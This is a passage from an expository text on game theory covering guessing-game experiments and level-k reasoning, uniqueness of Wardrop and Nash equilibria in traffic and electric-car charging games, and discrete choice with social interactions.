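If the target is p times the average and guesses must be whole numbers, there can be equilibria besides everyone guessing 0. For p = 2/3, the only other equilibrium is everyone guessing 1. For p = 0.9 and a large group, there are four others, at 1, 2, 3 and 4. For p of 1/2 or less, there are none. Repeated best response from high guesses stops at the highest equilibrium, while repeatedly eliminating dominated guesses usually leaves several possible guesses.

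Any real experiment has this feature to some degree, because experimenters have to round the average. In López's example, with p = 2/3 and calculations to one decimal place, 0 and 0.1 are both equilibria. The extra equilibrium hardly matters there, but when p is close to 1 there are many equilibria.

### First guesses

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the first detailed laboratory study. Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). After each round, Nagel wrote all the guesses, their average and the target on a blackboard. Three groups played with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3.

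The average first guess was 27.1 for p = 1/2, 36.7 for p = 2/3 and 60.1 for p = 4/3. In the groups where 0 was the equilibrium, nobody guessed 0, and only 6% guessed below 10. With p = 2/3, the best guess would have been about 25.

The guesses were not random either. They clustered in a way that Nagel explained by a limited number of reasoning steps, an approach now known as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and best-responds, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. Ignoring a player's own small effect on the average, a level-k player guesses 50pᵏ:

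| Steps, for p = 2/3 | Level-k guess | Highest guess left by elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

Almost half the first guesses with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 were near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Nagel could not use the sessions with p = 1/2 to distinguish level-k reasoning from elimination, because repeatedly halving 100 gives 50 and then the same numbers as repeatedly halving 50. With p = 2/3 the two columns of the table differ, and the guesses did not cluster around the numbers in the elimination column. The sessions with p = 4/3 are further evidence for level-k reasoning, since elimination rules out no guesses there, but the median guess was 66, almost exactly level 1.

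Guesses alone are still an imperfect measure of a player's level, because not everyone starts from 50. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) uses messages between teammates to identify levels. In one of its examples of level-2 reasoning, the player starts from 60, goes to 40 and ends at two-thirds of 40, or about 26.7. Someone who saw only that final guess could place the player between levels 1 and 2.

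It is also odd for a level-2 player to assume that everyone else is at exactly level 1. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, proposes a model in which players instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The model uses a Poisson distribution of levels, and an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. With that average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects their guesses to average 40, and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

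### Thousands of newspaper readers

Newspaper contests gave people days to think and offered larger prizes. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. The largest contest, described in *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Øvlisen, 2009), ran on the website of the Danish newspaper *Politiken* and attracted one in 280 Danes. All four contests used p = 2/3.

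| Contest | Guesses | Average | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | about 1,470 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | about 2,730 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| *Politiken* | 19,196 | 32.4 | 21.6 |

Guesses in all four contests peaked near 33 and 22. Between 6% and 12% of entrants in the first three contests chose an equilibrium number, but only about 2% did in *Politiken*. Øvlisen attributes the difference to *Politiken*'s more varied readership. The *Financial Times* accepted only whole numbers because its lawyer feared that decimals would turn the contest into illegal gambling. This restriction gave the game its second equilibrium at 1.

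These groups were so large that no reader could noticeably move the average, yet guesses were still far from the equilibrium of the limit game. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) used much smaller groups of three or seven players, with p = 0.7 or 0.9. The prize was $1.50 in groups of three and $3.50 in groups of seven. Groups of seven guessed closer to the equilibrium than groups of three. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because a player's own effect on the average lowers the best response more in a group of three, and when guesses must be whole numbers, López's condition gives the larger groups additional, higher equilibria.

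### Doubting others or missing the argument

A player who guesses 22 may not see that 0 is the equilibrium, or may see it and expect others to miss it. In the second case, 22 can be an excellent guess. Among newspaper readers who explained their guess, almost half identified 0 as the equilibrium, but 80% of those chose a higher number because they expected others to.

In the two-player prize game, 0 wins or ties whatever the other player does, so doubts about the other player's rationality cannot explain choosing a different number. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, found that a large majority did not choose 0, even in a sophisticated group. In their companion paper, *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (2007), only 13 of 132 first-year students in Barcelona chose 0 in the first round, and 28 guessed above 50. The group's guesses did not differ significantly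 from those of students who started with the many-player game. Most of these students had apparently not noticed that the lower number always wins with two players.

Chou and colleagues (2007) object to this reading and blame the unnatural way in which experimenters explain the two-player game. Øvlisen, who worked with Jean-Robert Tyran on this part of the research, agrees that the wording matters and expects that many more people would choose 0 if told outright that the lower number wins. But the elimination argument depends on players working out the consequences of the rules, and someone who needs to be told that the lower number wins is not doing so.

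Tyran and Øvlisen had 1,520 of the *Politiken* entrants play against a computer that picked a number at random, to remove any doubt about the opponent. Players with more education and better school grades were more likely to find the answer, 0, and had guessed closer to the target in the original contest. Tyran and Øvlisen conclude that individual errors explain the usual spread of guesses better than sophisticated players' doubts about others do.

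### What repetition teaches

In Nagel's four groups with p = 2/3, the average guess went from 36.7 to 23.9, 15.9 and 9.2 over the four rounds. It fell by about a third each time, or slightly more, as it would if everyone guessed two-thirds of the previous average. In the *Politiken* contest, 1,625 of the entrants played the same game again after seeing the first result. Their average guess was 21.7, almost exactly the first contest's target of 21.6.

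Guesses in Nagel's data fell because each round started from a lower average, not because people reasoned more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. The average fell more slowly than two steps would imply because some players always guessed high. Nagel proposed a simpler account, in which players aimed lower if they had guessed too high relative to the previous average, and higher if they had guessed too low. This described about 73% of the adjustments. The number of steps a player uses also does not seem to be a stable personal trait, since only about a quarter of the returning *Politiken* players used the same number in both rounds.

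Grosskopf and Nagel found that feedback mattered more than practice when fixed pairs played the two-player game ten times. By the last round, 74% of the players who saw their opponent's guesses chose 0, compared with 26% of those who learned only whether they had won and 25% of those who learned nothing. Most of the players with full feedback then raised their guesses when they moved to a larger group, as they should if they understood why 0 is safe only in pairs. But players who moved from a large group to a pair also raised their guesses, even though the lower number wins in a pair.

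A unique equilibrium was therefore a poor prediction of the first guess in all these experiments, but a fairly good prediction of the direction in which guesses moved once people saw the results. Uniqueness did not make play predictable, though. With p = 4/3, there are equilibria at both ends of the scale and common knowledge of rationality rules out no guess, yet 68% of Nagel's subjects chose exactly 100 in the fourth round. With p = 2/3, only one of 67 subjects had guessed below 1 by then. The slope of the response map explains both results. When the slope is above 1, guesses climb to the limit of 100, where the best response stops changing. When it is below 1, the best guess keeps falling along with the average, and someone who jumps straight to 0 will usually lose.

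## Drivers choosing roads by how crowded they are

Each additional car on a road makes things worse for the cars already there, as each additional unit of output does for sellers in a Cournot market. In 1952 John Glen Wardrop described how traffic settles when every driver chooses a route to minimize travel time or some other quantity. In what traffic engineers now call a Wardrop equilibrium, this quantity is the same on all routes in use and no lower on any unused route. As Altman and Touati explain in *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (2015), a single car has a negligible effect on congestion, so this is an equilibrium of the limit game, with drivers minimizing that quantity instead of maximizing a payoff.

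### Two roads

Suppose two roads lead into a city. A trip on the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it, and a trip on the wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road is faster whenever x is below 1, so in the limit game drivers keep switching to it until they are all there. Both roads then take one hour, and no driver can save time by switching back. The narrow road then benefits no one, since every trip would also take one hour without it. If half the drivers took each road, the average trip would take 0.75 hours.

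Now let N operators, such as delivery companies, each route 1/N of the traffic. An operator can split its vehicles between the roads and wants to minimise their total cost. The population average is the mean share of vehicles that the operators send down the narrow road. It includes each operator's own share and is equal to x. An operator that puts an amount y of traffic on the narrow road has a total cost of

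yx + (1/N − y) = 1/N − y(1 − x).

The term y(1 − x) is the profit of a Cournot firm with output y when total output is x and m = 1. The equilibrium is therefore the Cournot equilibrium, with y = 1/(N + 1) and x = N/(N + 1). The average cost of a trip is x² + (1 − x) = 1 − N/(N + 1)².

| Operators | Share on the narrow road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
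| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Limit game | 1 | 1 |

More players make the outcome worse because each extra vehicle on the narrow road delays all the vehicles already on it. A single operator that owns all the vehicles takes the whole delay into account, while each of ten operators counts a tenth of it and an individual driver counts none. In a Cournot market, additional firms also reduce the sellers' combined profit, but buyers gain from the lower price, whereas the road has no buyers to benefit from the lost savings.

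Merging operators therefore helps traffic as a whole, but it can hurt the operators that merge. With three equal operators, x is 3/4 and each operator's average cost is 0.81. If two merge, the two remaining operators each put 1/3 of all traffic on the narrow road, and x falls to 2/3. The average cost over all traffic falls to 0.78, but the merged operator's average rises to 0.83. The third operator's average falls to 0.67, because it now sends all its vehicles down the narrow road, where the merged operator sends fewer than its two parts did before. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) recounts a similar paradox that Catoni and Pallottino found when a group of individual drivers merges into one operator.

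Four operators overshoot if they all best-respond to the previous day's traffic, as four Cournot firms do when they best-respond to the previous period's output. Unless the operators start exactly at x = 0.8, they end up alternating between sending all their traffic down the narrow road one day and half of it the next.

### The monotonicity condition

With more than two roads, the population average is a list of shares. Let m(r) be the share of traffic on road r, and let F(r, m) be the cost of that road when traffic is distributed according to m. The monotonicity condition requires that, for any two distributions m and m′,

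Σ (F(r, m) − F(r, m′))(m(r) − m′(r)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all roads. Roughly, when traffic shifts, the roads that gain traffic have to become costlier relative to the roads that lose it. In the strict form of the condition, the sum is positive whenever m and m′ differ.

The strict form allows only one equilibrium. Suppose that m and m′ are both equilibria. Under m, drivers use only the cheapest roads, so at the costs F(r, m) no other distribution of traffic is cheaper on average:

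Σ F(r, m)(m′(r) − m(r)) ≥ 0.

The same holds for m′:

Σ F(r, m′)(m(r) − m′(r)) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and reversing the sign gives

Σ (F(r, m) − F(r, m′))(m(r) − m′(r)) ≤ 0.

If m and m′ were different, this would contradict the strict condition, so they are the same.

If the travel time on each road depends only on that road's traffic and never falls as traffic increases, no term in the sum is negative. In the two-road example, the narrow road contributes (x − x′)² and the wide road contributes zero. The sum is positive whenever x and x′ differ, so the condition holds strictly even though the travel time on one road is constant.

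The condition can fail when traffic on one road slows down another. Suppose two roads cross, and the travel time on each is its own share of traffic plus k times the other road's share. Moving an amount d of traffic from one road to the other makes the sum 2(1 − k)d², so the condition holds strictly if k is below 1 and fails if k is above 1. When k is above 1, traffic on the other road delays a driver more than the same amount of traffic on their own road. There are then three equilibria, in which everyone uses the first road, everyone uses the second, or half use each. The travel time is 1 in the first two and (1 + k)/2, which is longer, in the even split.

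For two options, the condition plays the same role as a decreasing response map, which crosses the diagonal only once. It also works for more than two options, where there is no single diagonal. Lasry and Lions made it a standard tool for mean-field games. Researchers who study how populations adjust their behaviour call games that satisfy it "stable" or "dissipative". Jacquot and Wan (2018) note these terms in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, where they extend the definition to infinitely many types of player and show that the strict form still gives a unique equilibrium.

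### Minimising a potential

In 1956 the economist Martin Beckmann and two co-authors found another way to prove uniqueness, which also gives a way to compute the equilibrium. Suppose the cost c of each road depends only on its own traffic. Beckmann's potential adds up the area under each road's cost curve, from zero to the road's current traffic:

B(m) = Σ ∫ c(s) ds, with s running from 0 to m(r) on each road r.

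Moving a little traffic from one road to another changes B, per unit moved, by the new road's travel time minus the old road's. At a minimum of B, no such move can lower it, so no driver can find a faster road. If travel times never fall as traffic increases, B is convex and its minima are exactly the equilibria. If travel times strictly increase, B has only one minimum.

In the two-road example, B = x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1. The total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Drivers acting separately therefore minimise B rather than the total travel time, which a city would want to minimise.

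The N-operator version also has a potential. If all operators behave alike, it is

(1 + 1/N)x²/2 + (1 − x).

This equals the total cost when there is one operator and approaches Beckmann's potential as N grows. Its minimum is at x = N/(N + 1), as before. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses proved that operators' equilibria minimise a convex potential whenever cost curves are straight lines and the same for everyone. But Harks (2026) notes in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that a game between operators generally has no potential when costs are quadratic. The game between individual drivers still has one, because Beckmann's construction works for any cost curve.

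A potential guarantees a unique equilibrium only if it is convex. The crossing roads have a potential for every k, but it is concave when k is above 1. It then has a minimum at each end and a maximum at the even split, and all three points are equilibria.

### When only the totals are unique

These arguments show that the amount of traffic on each road is unique, but they don't determine which drivers are on it, since two identical drivers can swap roads without changing anyone's travel time. On a network, even the number of drivers on each complete route can vary. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a northern and a southern road, and every road carries half the traffic. The drivers who start on the northern road can all stay north, or they can all cross to the south halfway while the other drivers cross to the north. Every road carries the same traffic in both cases.

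The total traffic on each road can also vary between equilibria when delays are constant. *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, by Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, mentions two parallel roads that each have a delay of 1 however many drivers use them. Any split of traffic between the two roads is an equilibrium, and the delays are the same in every such equilibrium.

So far, we have assumed that each road is equally bad for everyone using it. If drivers differ in how much they mind crowding, the monotonicity condition can fail. Igal Milchtaich proves in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* that the total number of drivers on each road at equilibrium is still unique if each driver picks one road from a common list and always likes a road less when it is more crowded.

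His argument compares two equilibria, which could be Monday's and Tuesday's traffic. Consider the roads that carry more traffic on Monday:

- Drivers who do at least as well on Monday as on Tuesday avoid these roads on Monday. If they used one of them, it would have been better for them on Tuesday, when it was emptier.
- Drivers who do worse on Monday all use these roads on Tuesday. Any other road is at least as good on Monday as on Tuesday, so a driver who used one on Tuesday could do just as well on Monday.

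Therefore, only drivers who do worse on Monday use these roads that day, and all of those drivers use them on Tuesday. The roads cannot have more traffic on Monday after all, so the totals are the same on both days.

Milchtaich also shows that the equilibrium is usually unique, meaning that the number of drivers of each type on each road is the same in every equilibrium. Uniqueness can fail if, for example, commuters and lorry drivers are both indifferent between the same two roads, because some commuters could then trade places with the same number of lorries. But for both groups to be indifferent, the split of traffic between the two roads has to satisfy two equations, one for each group. Since the split is the only unknown, it satisfies both only by coincidence, and a small change in tastes removes the coincidence.

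Small populations are different because they can have many equilibria. If there are as many drivers as roads and sharing a road is bad enough, every assignment of one driver to each road is an equilibrium. With four drivers and four roads, there are 24 such equilibria. Two drivers may both prefer to trade roads, but neither wants to move alone.

When users of a network differ, the total traffic on each road and the users' costs can also vary between equilibria. *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (Milchtaich, 2005) shows that only several simple kinds of network, and certain combinations of them, guarantee that each user's cost is the same in every equilibrium. *Uniqueness of equilibrium on rings* notes that the flows are unique on any network if users' cost functions differ only by constants, for example because some users dislike a particular road regardless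 of traffic.

### The distance between Nash and Wardrop equilibria

Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the distance between a Nash and a Wardrop equilibrium is at most L/(α√N). At any given profile, a Nash player and a Wardrop player assign different marginal costs to an action only because the Nash player counts their own effect on the average. This difference is at most L/N for each player, so its Euclidean norm across all N players is at most L/√N. Strong monotonicity with constant α means that moving the profile by a distance z changes the marginal costs by at least αz. A difference of L/√N in marginal costs can therefore move the equilibrium by at most L/(α√N).

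The proof assumes that all actions lie in one bounded convex set, that costs are smooth and convex in a player's own action, and that L does not grow with N. Paccagnan and colleagues do not need the population to grow by adding identical copies of the original players, which an earlier bound for routing games also required.

In the two-road example, this bound is useless. Congestion is the operators' only cost, and each operator's influence on it shrinks as N grows, so α is only 1/N. With L = 1, the bound is √N, which is already the largest possible distance between two lists of N shares between 0 and 1.

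Paccagnan and colleagues have a separate result for such cases, where players simply pay a price that depends on the average. It bounds the distance between the two population averages by

√(2RL/(αN)),

where R is the size of the largest possible action and α now measures how strongly the price rises with the average. The theorem does not require the individual choices in the Wardrop equilibrium to be unique. In the two-road example R, L and α are all 1, so the bound is √(2/N). The true distance is 1/(N + 1). For 100 operators, that is 0.01, against a bound of 0.14.

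Others have proved convergence without a rate, or for different populations. Jacquot and Wan report that Haurie and Marcotte split operators into smaller and smaller equal parts and showed that the Nash equilibria converge to the Wardrop equilibrium. Wan later allowed operators of unequal size to share the roads with individual drivers. Jacquot and Wan use the connection in reverse, approximating the equilibrium of a limit game with equilibria of finite games, because a limit game with infinitely many types of player is hard to solve directly and there are more algorithms for finite games.

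### Charging electric cars

Drivers who need to charge an electric car by morning choose among hours instead of roads, and electricity costs more in hours when many other cars are charging. In the model that Paccagnan and colleagues use, each car needs a certain amount of energy, and its driver chooses how much to charge in each of 24 hours, within that car's limits. The price in each hour rises with the average charging of all cars and with households' other demand for electricity.

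Paccagnan and colleagues add a cap on the average charging of electric cars in each hour, because the grid can deliver only so much power. A shared cap usually creates a continuum of equilibria, since there are many ways to divide the burden of staying below it among the cars. They study the equilibria in which every car faces the same extra price for using scarce capacity.

In this game, rising prices are enough to ensure that these Wardrop equilibria all have the same average charging. To prove that the Nash equilibrium is unique, the paper also assumes that the price does not curve upward too sharply. If the price does curve too sharply, the paper's method for computing the Nash equilibrium may fail, but a grid operator can still compute a Wardrop equilibrium, and the bound on the distance between the Nash and Wardrop averages limits the error. In simulations, this distance fell at roughly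 the same rate as the bound, 1/√N, but was much smaller than the bound. The paper also applies its results to route choice in Oldenburg, Germany, with limits on access to some roads.

Uniqueness does not ensure that cars will find the equilibrium. If every car charges in the hours that were cheapest last night, those hours become the most expensive. Zhongjing Ma, Duncan Callaway and Ian Hiskens dealt with this by adding a penalty for deviating from the average charging schedule. A simplified version shows why it helps. Let A(t) be the average charging that cars expect in hour t, and let the price be p(t) = b(t) + kA(t), where b(t) reflects other demand. A car that charges u(t) pays

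Σ [p(t)u(t) + δ(u(t) − A(t))²],

where δ is the strength of the penalty. If all cars need the same amount of energy and no hourly limit binds, the best response is

u(t) = A(t) − (p(t) − average price)/(2δ).

Each car now starts from the average schedule and shifts some charging from expensive hours to cheap ones. Every night, the deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − k/(2δ). The response map is a contraction if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires δ > k/4.

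Suppose there are two equally attractive hours, k is 1, and each car needs one unit of energy. If 80% of charging takes place in the first hour and δ is 1, that share falls to 65%, then 57.5%, and converges to 50%. If δ is 0.2, the share goes from 80% to 5%, then keeps alternating between 100% and 0%.

The contraction still holds when charging is limited. Each car then picks the feasible schedule closest to A(t) − p(t)/(2δ). Moving two schedules to the closest points in the same convex set never increases the distance between them, so the factor stays at most as large as before. The same argument applies when cars have different limits and energy needs.

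If all the cars are identical, the penalty does not change the equilibrium, because every car follows the average and the penalty is zero. When cars differ, the penalty pulls them towards the average even when another schedule would be cheaper. A very large δ also slows convergence, because the factor approaches 1.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games*, instead penalise each car for deviating from its own target schedule. If the penalty is δ times the squared deviation, each unit increase in the expected average lowers the best response by k/(2δ), so the map is a contraction when δ is above k/2. This requires a penalty twice as strong as in Ma, Callaway and Hiskens's method, and the penalty generally changes the equilibrium even when the cars are identical. In the simulations by Peng and colleagues,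 the penalty is far above this threshold, and the contraction factor is at most 0.05 if the shared grid limit is ignored.

They also prove that their Wardrop equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√N, even when the grid limit is uncertain and the cars must meet it in the worst case. The LD/N bound on the gain from deviating also holds with shared limits, and it has the smaller order 1/N.

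A coordinator can also steady the process by changing what the cars respond to. In one algorithm by Paccagnan and colleagues, the coordinator announces the mean of the averages from all past rounds, much as in fictitious play. Each new round then changes the announcement less than the one before.

### A few large operators on a network

For individual drivers on a network, the equilibrium delays are unique under weak conditions. Large operators may have more than one equilibrium, even if each road delays all of them equally. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the first examples, which settled a question that Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses had raised.

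Two parallel roads cannot produce such an example if costs are convex and strictly increasing. An operator with an amount y on a road with total traffic x has a marginal cost of c(x) + yc′(x), where the second term is the delay to its own vehicles. Suppose there are two different equilibria. One road, say the left, has at least as much total traffic in the second equilibrium as in the first. Some operator must then have more of its own traffic on the left road in the second equilibrium, so its marginal cost is higher on the left and lower on the right than in the first. But this operator used the right road in the first equilibrium, so its marginal cost on the left was already at least as high as on the right. In the second equilibrium it is strictly higher on the left, so the operator would not have moved traffic there, which is a contradiction.

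*Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) proves that the equilibrium is unique for a much broader class of games, which includes any number of parallel roads and operators with different cost functions. For straight-line costs, it also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the equilibrium exactly. The algorithm divides traffic into large packets, finds an equilibrium for them, and then repeatedly halves the packets.

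On a more complicated network, the argument for two roads needs a loop around which some operator's traffic shifts in the same direction as total traffic. If there is always such a loop, the equilibrium is unique. Bhaskar and colleagues work out which networks guarantee this, and the answer depends on how many kinds of operator there are:

- With two operators, the equilibrium is unique for all cost functions of the kind they consider if and only if the network does not contain four junctions that are all connected to each other, directly or through other roads.
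- With more than two types of operator, differing in size or in where their traffic starts and ends, uniqueness requires a narrower class of networks that are close to parallel roads.

If all operators are the same size and share a start and a destination, the equilibrium is unique on any network.

Costs that do not curve too sharply also prevent multiple equilibria. In *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics*, Harks finds the exact limit for N operators:

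xc″(x) ≤ [2(N + 1)/(N − 1)] c′(x).

If all costs satisfy this condition and the marginal cost for a sole user, c(x) + xc′(x), strictly increases, every network has a unique equilibrium. If a cost function violates the condition, some network whose roads use scaled and shifted versions of that function has several equilibria. For costs that rise with a power of traffic, the highest whole-number power that satisfies the condition is 7 with two operators, 5 with three, 4 with four or five, and 3 with six or more. Traffic planners have long used a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. With six or more operators, that formula does not guarantee a unique equilibrium on every network.

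The same inequality determines whether gradual adjustment is always stable. In the process that Harks studies, operators continuously shift traffic towards the routes with the lowest current marginal costs, with a small penalty that smooths their choices. In at least one game with three operators and costs of degree six, traffic moves away from a resting point after a slight disturbance. Gradual adjustment stabilised the linear Cournot market for any number of firms, but it does not always stabilise traffic.

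For individual drivers, it is enough that costs increase with traffic. With N operators, the limit gets stricter as N grows because the condition must hold for every way of dividing traffic among them, including very unequal ones. In the worst case for the inequality, one operator has all the traffic on a road and starts to withdraw it while the other N − 1 move in. Adding operators does not make that operator any smaller, so the game does not approach the limit game.

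## Choosing between two options when others' choices matter

A road becomes less attractive as more drivers choose it, but a messaging app, a language or a strike becomes more attractive as more people join. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, set out what became the standard model of such choices. Each person picks −1 or +1. An average choice of 0 means an even split, and an average of 0.5 means that three-quarters of people pick +1. The payoff from choosing ω is

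hω + Jωm + ε(ω).

Here m is the average choice a person expects from the others. The bias h is common to everyone and favours +1 if it is positive. J is the strength of others' influence, and if it is positive, people gain by siding with the majority they expect. The last term, ε(ω), is the person's taste for each option, which only they know.

A person picks +1 if 2(h + Jm) is greater than ε(−1) − ε(+1), their private preference for −1. Brock and Durlauf assume that this difference is below any number z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is a logistic distribution, similar in shape to a normal one. A large β means that tastes vary little from person to person. With β close to zero, tastes vary so much that neither the bias nor the others have much influence. The probability of picking +1 is then

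p = 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm))),

and the expected choice is p − (1 − p), which simplifies to tanh(β(h + Jm)). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. In equilibrium people expect the right average, so

m = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

### One equilibrium or three

The right-hand side of this equation is the response map. Its slope is largest where h + Jm = 0, and the slope there is βJ. If J is positive and βJ is at most 1, the curve therefore crosses the diagonal only once. If βJ is above 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle and flatter at both ends, so it can cross three times. With no bias (h = 0), it always crosses three times, because it passes through zero, rises above the diagonal, and is below it again by m = 1, and the negative side is the mirror image.

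For βJ = 1.5, the equilibria are:

| Bias, βh | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | −0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | none | none | 0.94 |

As the bias grows, the lowest and middle equilibria merge and disappear. They merge where the curve just touches the diagonal and so has a slope of 1. The slope at any equilibrium is βJ(1 − m²), so this happens at m = −0.58, and the equilibrium equation then gives βh ≈ 0.21. At that point 21% of people choose +1, but if the bias increases any further, the only remaining equilibrium is the one where 96% do. If the bias then returns to its earlier value, most people keep choosing +1, because the high equilibrium exists until βh falls below −0.21.

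If everyone repeatedly responds to the previous round's average, each round multiplies a small deviation from an equilibrium by about βJ(1 − m²). With no bias, this factor is 0.39 at the two outer equilibria, which are therefore stable, and 1.5 at the middle one, which is unstable because a small increase in the number of people choosing +1 leads to a larger increase in the next round. From 0.1, the average rises to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.58, and eventually reaches 0.86.

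None of this requires a logistic curve. The response map is steep wherever many people are close to indifferent, and tastes that cluster around several values can make it steep in several places. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* notes that a taste distribution with n peaks can produce 2n + 1 equilibria. Volpe (2026) proves in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* that the number of equilibria is finite and odd for almost all taste distributions.

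Volpe also lets J differ between groups and take negative values, which describe people who want to stand out. If everyone wants to differ from everyone else, there is only one equilibrium, but repeated best response can overshoot it, as it does with four Cournot firms. For βJ = −1.5 and no bias, the average choice ends up alternating between −0.86 and 0.86. Two groups that each want to differ from the other can have several stable equilibria. In Volpe's example, both groups would benefit from a vaccine, but most people take it in only one of them, and each group prefers the equilibrium in which most of its own members take it.

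### Largest and smallest equilibria

When J is positive, choices are strategic complements, and much of the pattern above holds for complements in general. Vives and Vravosinos explain in their survey that games with strategic complements always have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, even when payoffs are not smooth or actions come in whole units.

Repeated best response finds both the largest and the smallest equilibrium. Suppose that everyone starts at the highest possible action. The average cannot rise from there, and because the response map is increasing, it cannot rise in any later round either. The averages fall until they reach an equilibrium. This must be the largest one, because an average above an equilibrium always produces a response at or above it, so the averages cannot fall past any equilibrium. Starting from the lowest action leads to the smallest equilibrium in the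 same way.

As in the guessing game, players can also narrow the range of possible averages by reasoning alone. With βJ = 1.5 and no bias, the highest average they can expect falls from 1 to 0.91, then to 0.88, and so on down to 0.86. The same argument raises the lowest average from −1 to −0.86, so reasoning rules out every average outside the range from −0.86 to 0.86 and none inside it. When the two ends coincide, only one equilibrium remains, and repeated best response reaches it from any starting point. In some games, such as currency attacks, private signals can also make the two ends coincide.

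When there are several equilibria, the theory also predicts that a change making higher actions more attractive raises both the largest and the smallest. If players start at any of the old equilibria and respond to the change, they move to a higher one. The equilibrium in the middle column of the table instead falls as the bias towards +1 rises. Vives and Vravosinos cite a result by Federico Echenique that an equilibrium that moves in the wrong direction like this must be unstable, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a policy change.

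The traders in Vives's example all prefer their largest equilibrium because each gains when others raise their effort. Here, people don't all prefer the largest equilibrium, because someone with a strong taste for −1 is worse off when most others choose +1. But averaged over tastes, people do better at the equilibrium that the common bias favours. Volpe finds that choices are also closest to unanimous at that equilibrium.

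### What the number of people changes

The number of people, N, does not appear in the equilibrium equation because each person's payoff is linear in the average of the others' choices. Only the expected value of that average matters, and if every other person has an expected choice of m, it equals m for any N. If the payoff depended instead on the square of the average, the relevant expected value would be m² + (1 − m²)/(N − 1), and the equilibria would change with N.

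When J is positive, the equation also gives every equilibrium of the N-player game, because all players must have the same expected choice. Suppose one person had a higher expected choice than another. The two face the same people apart from each other, so the first would face the lower average and should have the lower expected choice, which is a contradiction.

The realised average tends to be closer to m in larger groups. Because tastes are independent, its standard deviation is √((1 − m²)/N) for N people. At the equilibrium of 0.86, where 93% are expected to choose +1, this standard deviation is 0.05 for a hundred people and 0.005 for ten thousand. In the group of a hundred, the number choosing +1 typically differs from 93 by two or three.

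If people choose once, the scatter has no further consequences. But if they revise their choices in response to what others are currently doing, chance can carry the whole population from one stable average to the other. Suppose that one randomly selected person reconsiders at a time, with a fresh draw of private taste. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, analyse this process in a model of a magnet, where atoms take the place of people and there is no bias. They calculate how long it takes until the starting point no longer matters:

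- If βJ is below 1, the number of revisions per person grows only as the logarithm of N. For βJ = 0.5 and a thousand people, it is about seven.
- At βJ = 1, it grows as √N.
- If βJ is above 1, it grows exponentially with N.

For βJ = 1.5, their formula has the wait growing in proportion to e^(0.115N), where N is the number of people. Every six additional people double the wait, and going from 50 people to 100 makes it about 300 times as long. The wait is long because the average has to cross zero. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, show that if the average cannot change sign, the population settles about as quickly as it does when βJ is below 1.

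*Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2021) gives an example with 50 people, βJ = 1.5 and a slight bias, βh = 0.025. In the long run, this population spends most of its time on the favoured side, but the time scale for reaching that pattern is about 1,289 revisions per person, or more than a century if people reconsider once a month. A group that starts on the wrong side, for instance with an inferior heating technology, could therefore stay there for any period of practical interest.

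When someone joins the majority, the others together gain as much from the extra conformity as that person does, so altruists, who care equally about everyone, behave as if J were twice as large. With βJ = 0.75, selfish people have one equilibrium, but altruists have three, as selfish people would with βJ = 1.5. Holehouse and Pollitt find that altruists agree with each other more but are also more likely to get stuck on the inferior option.

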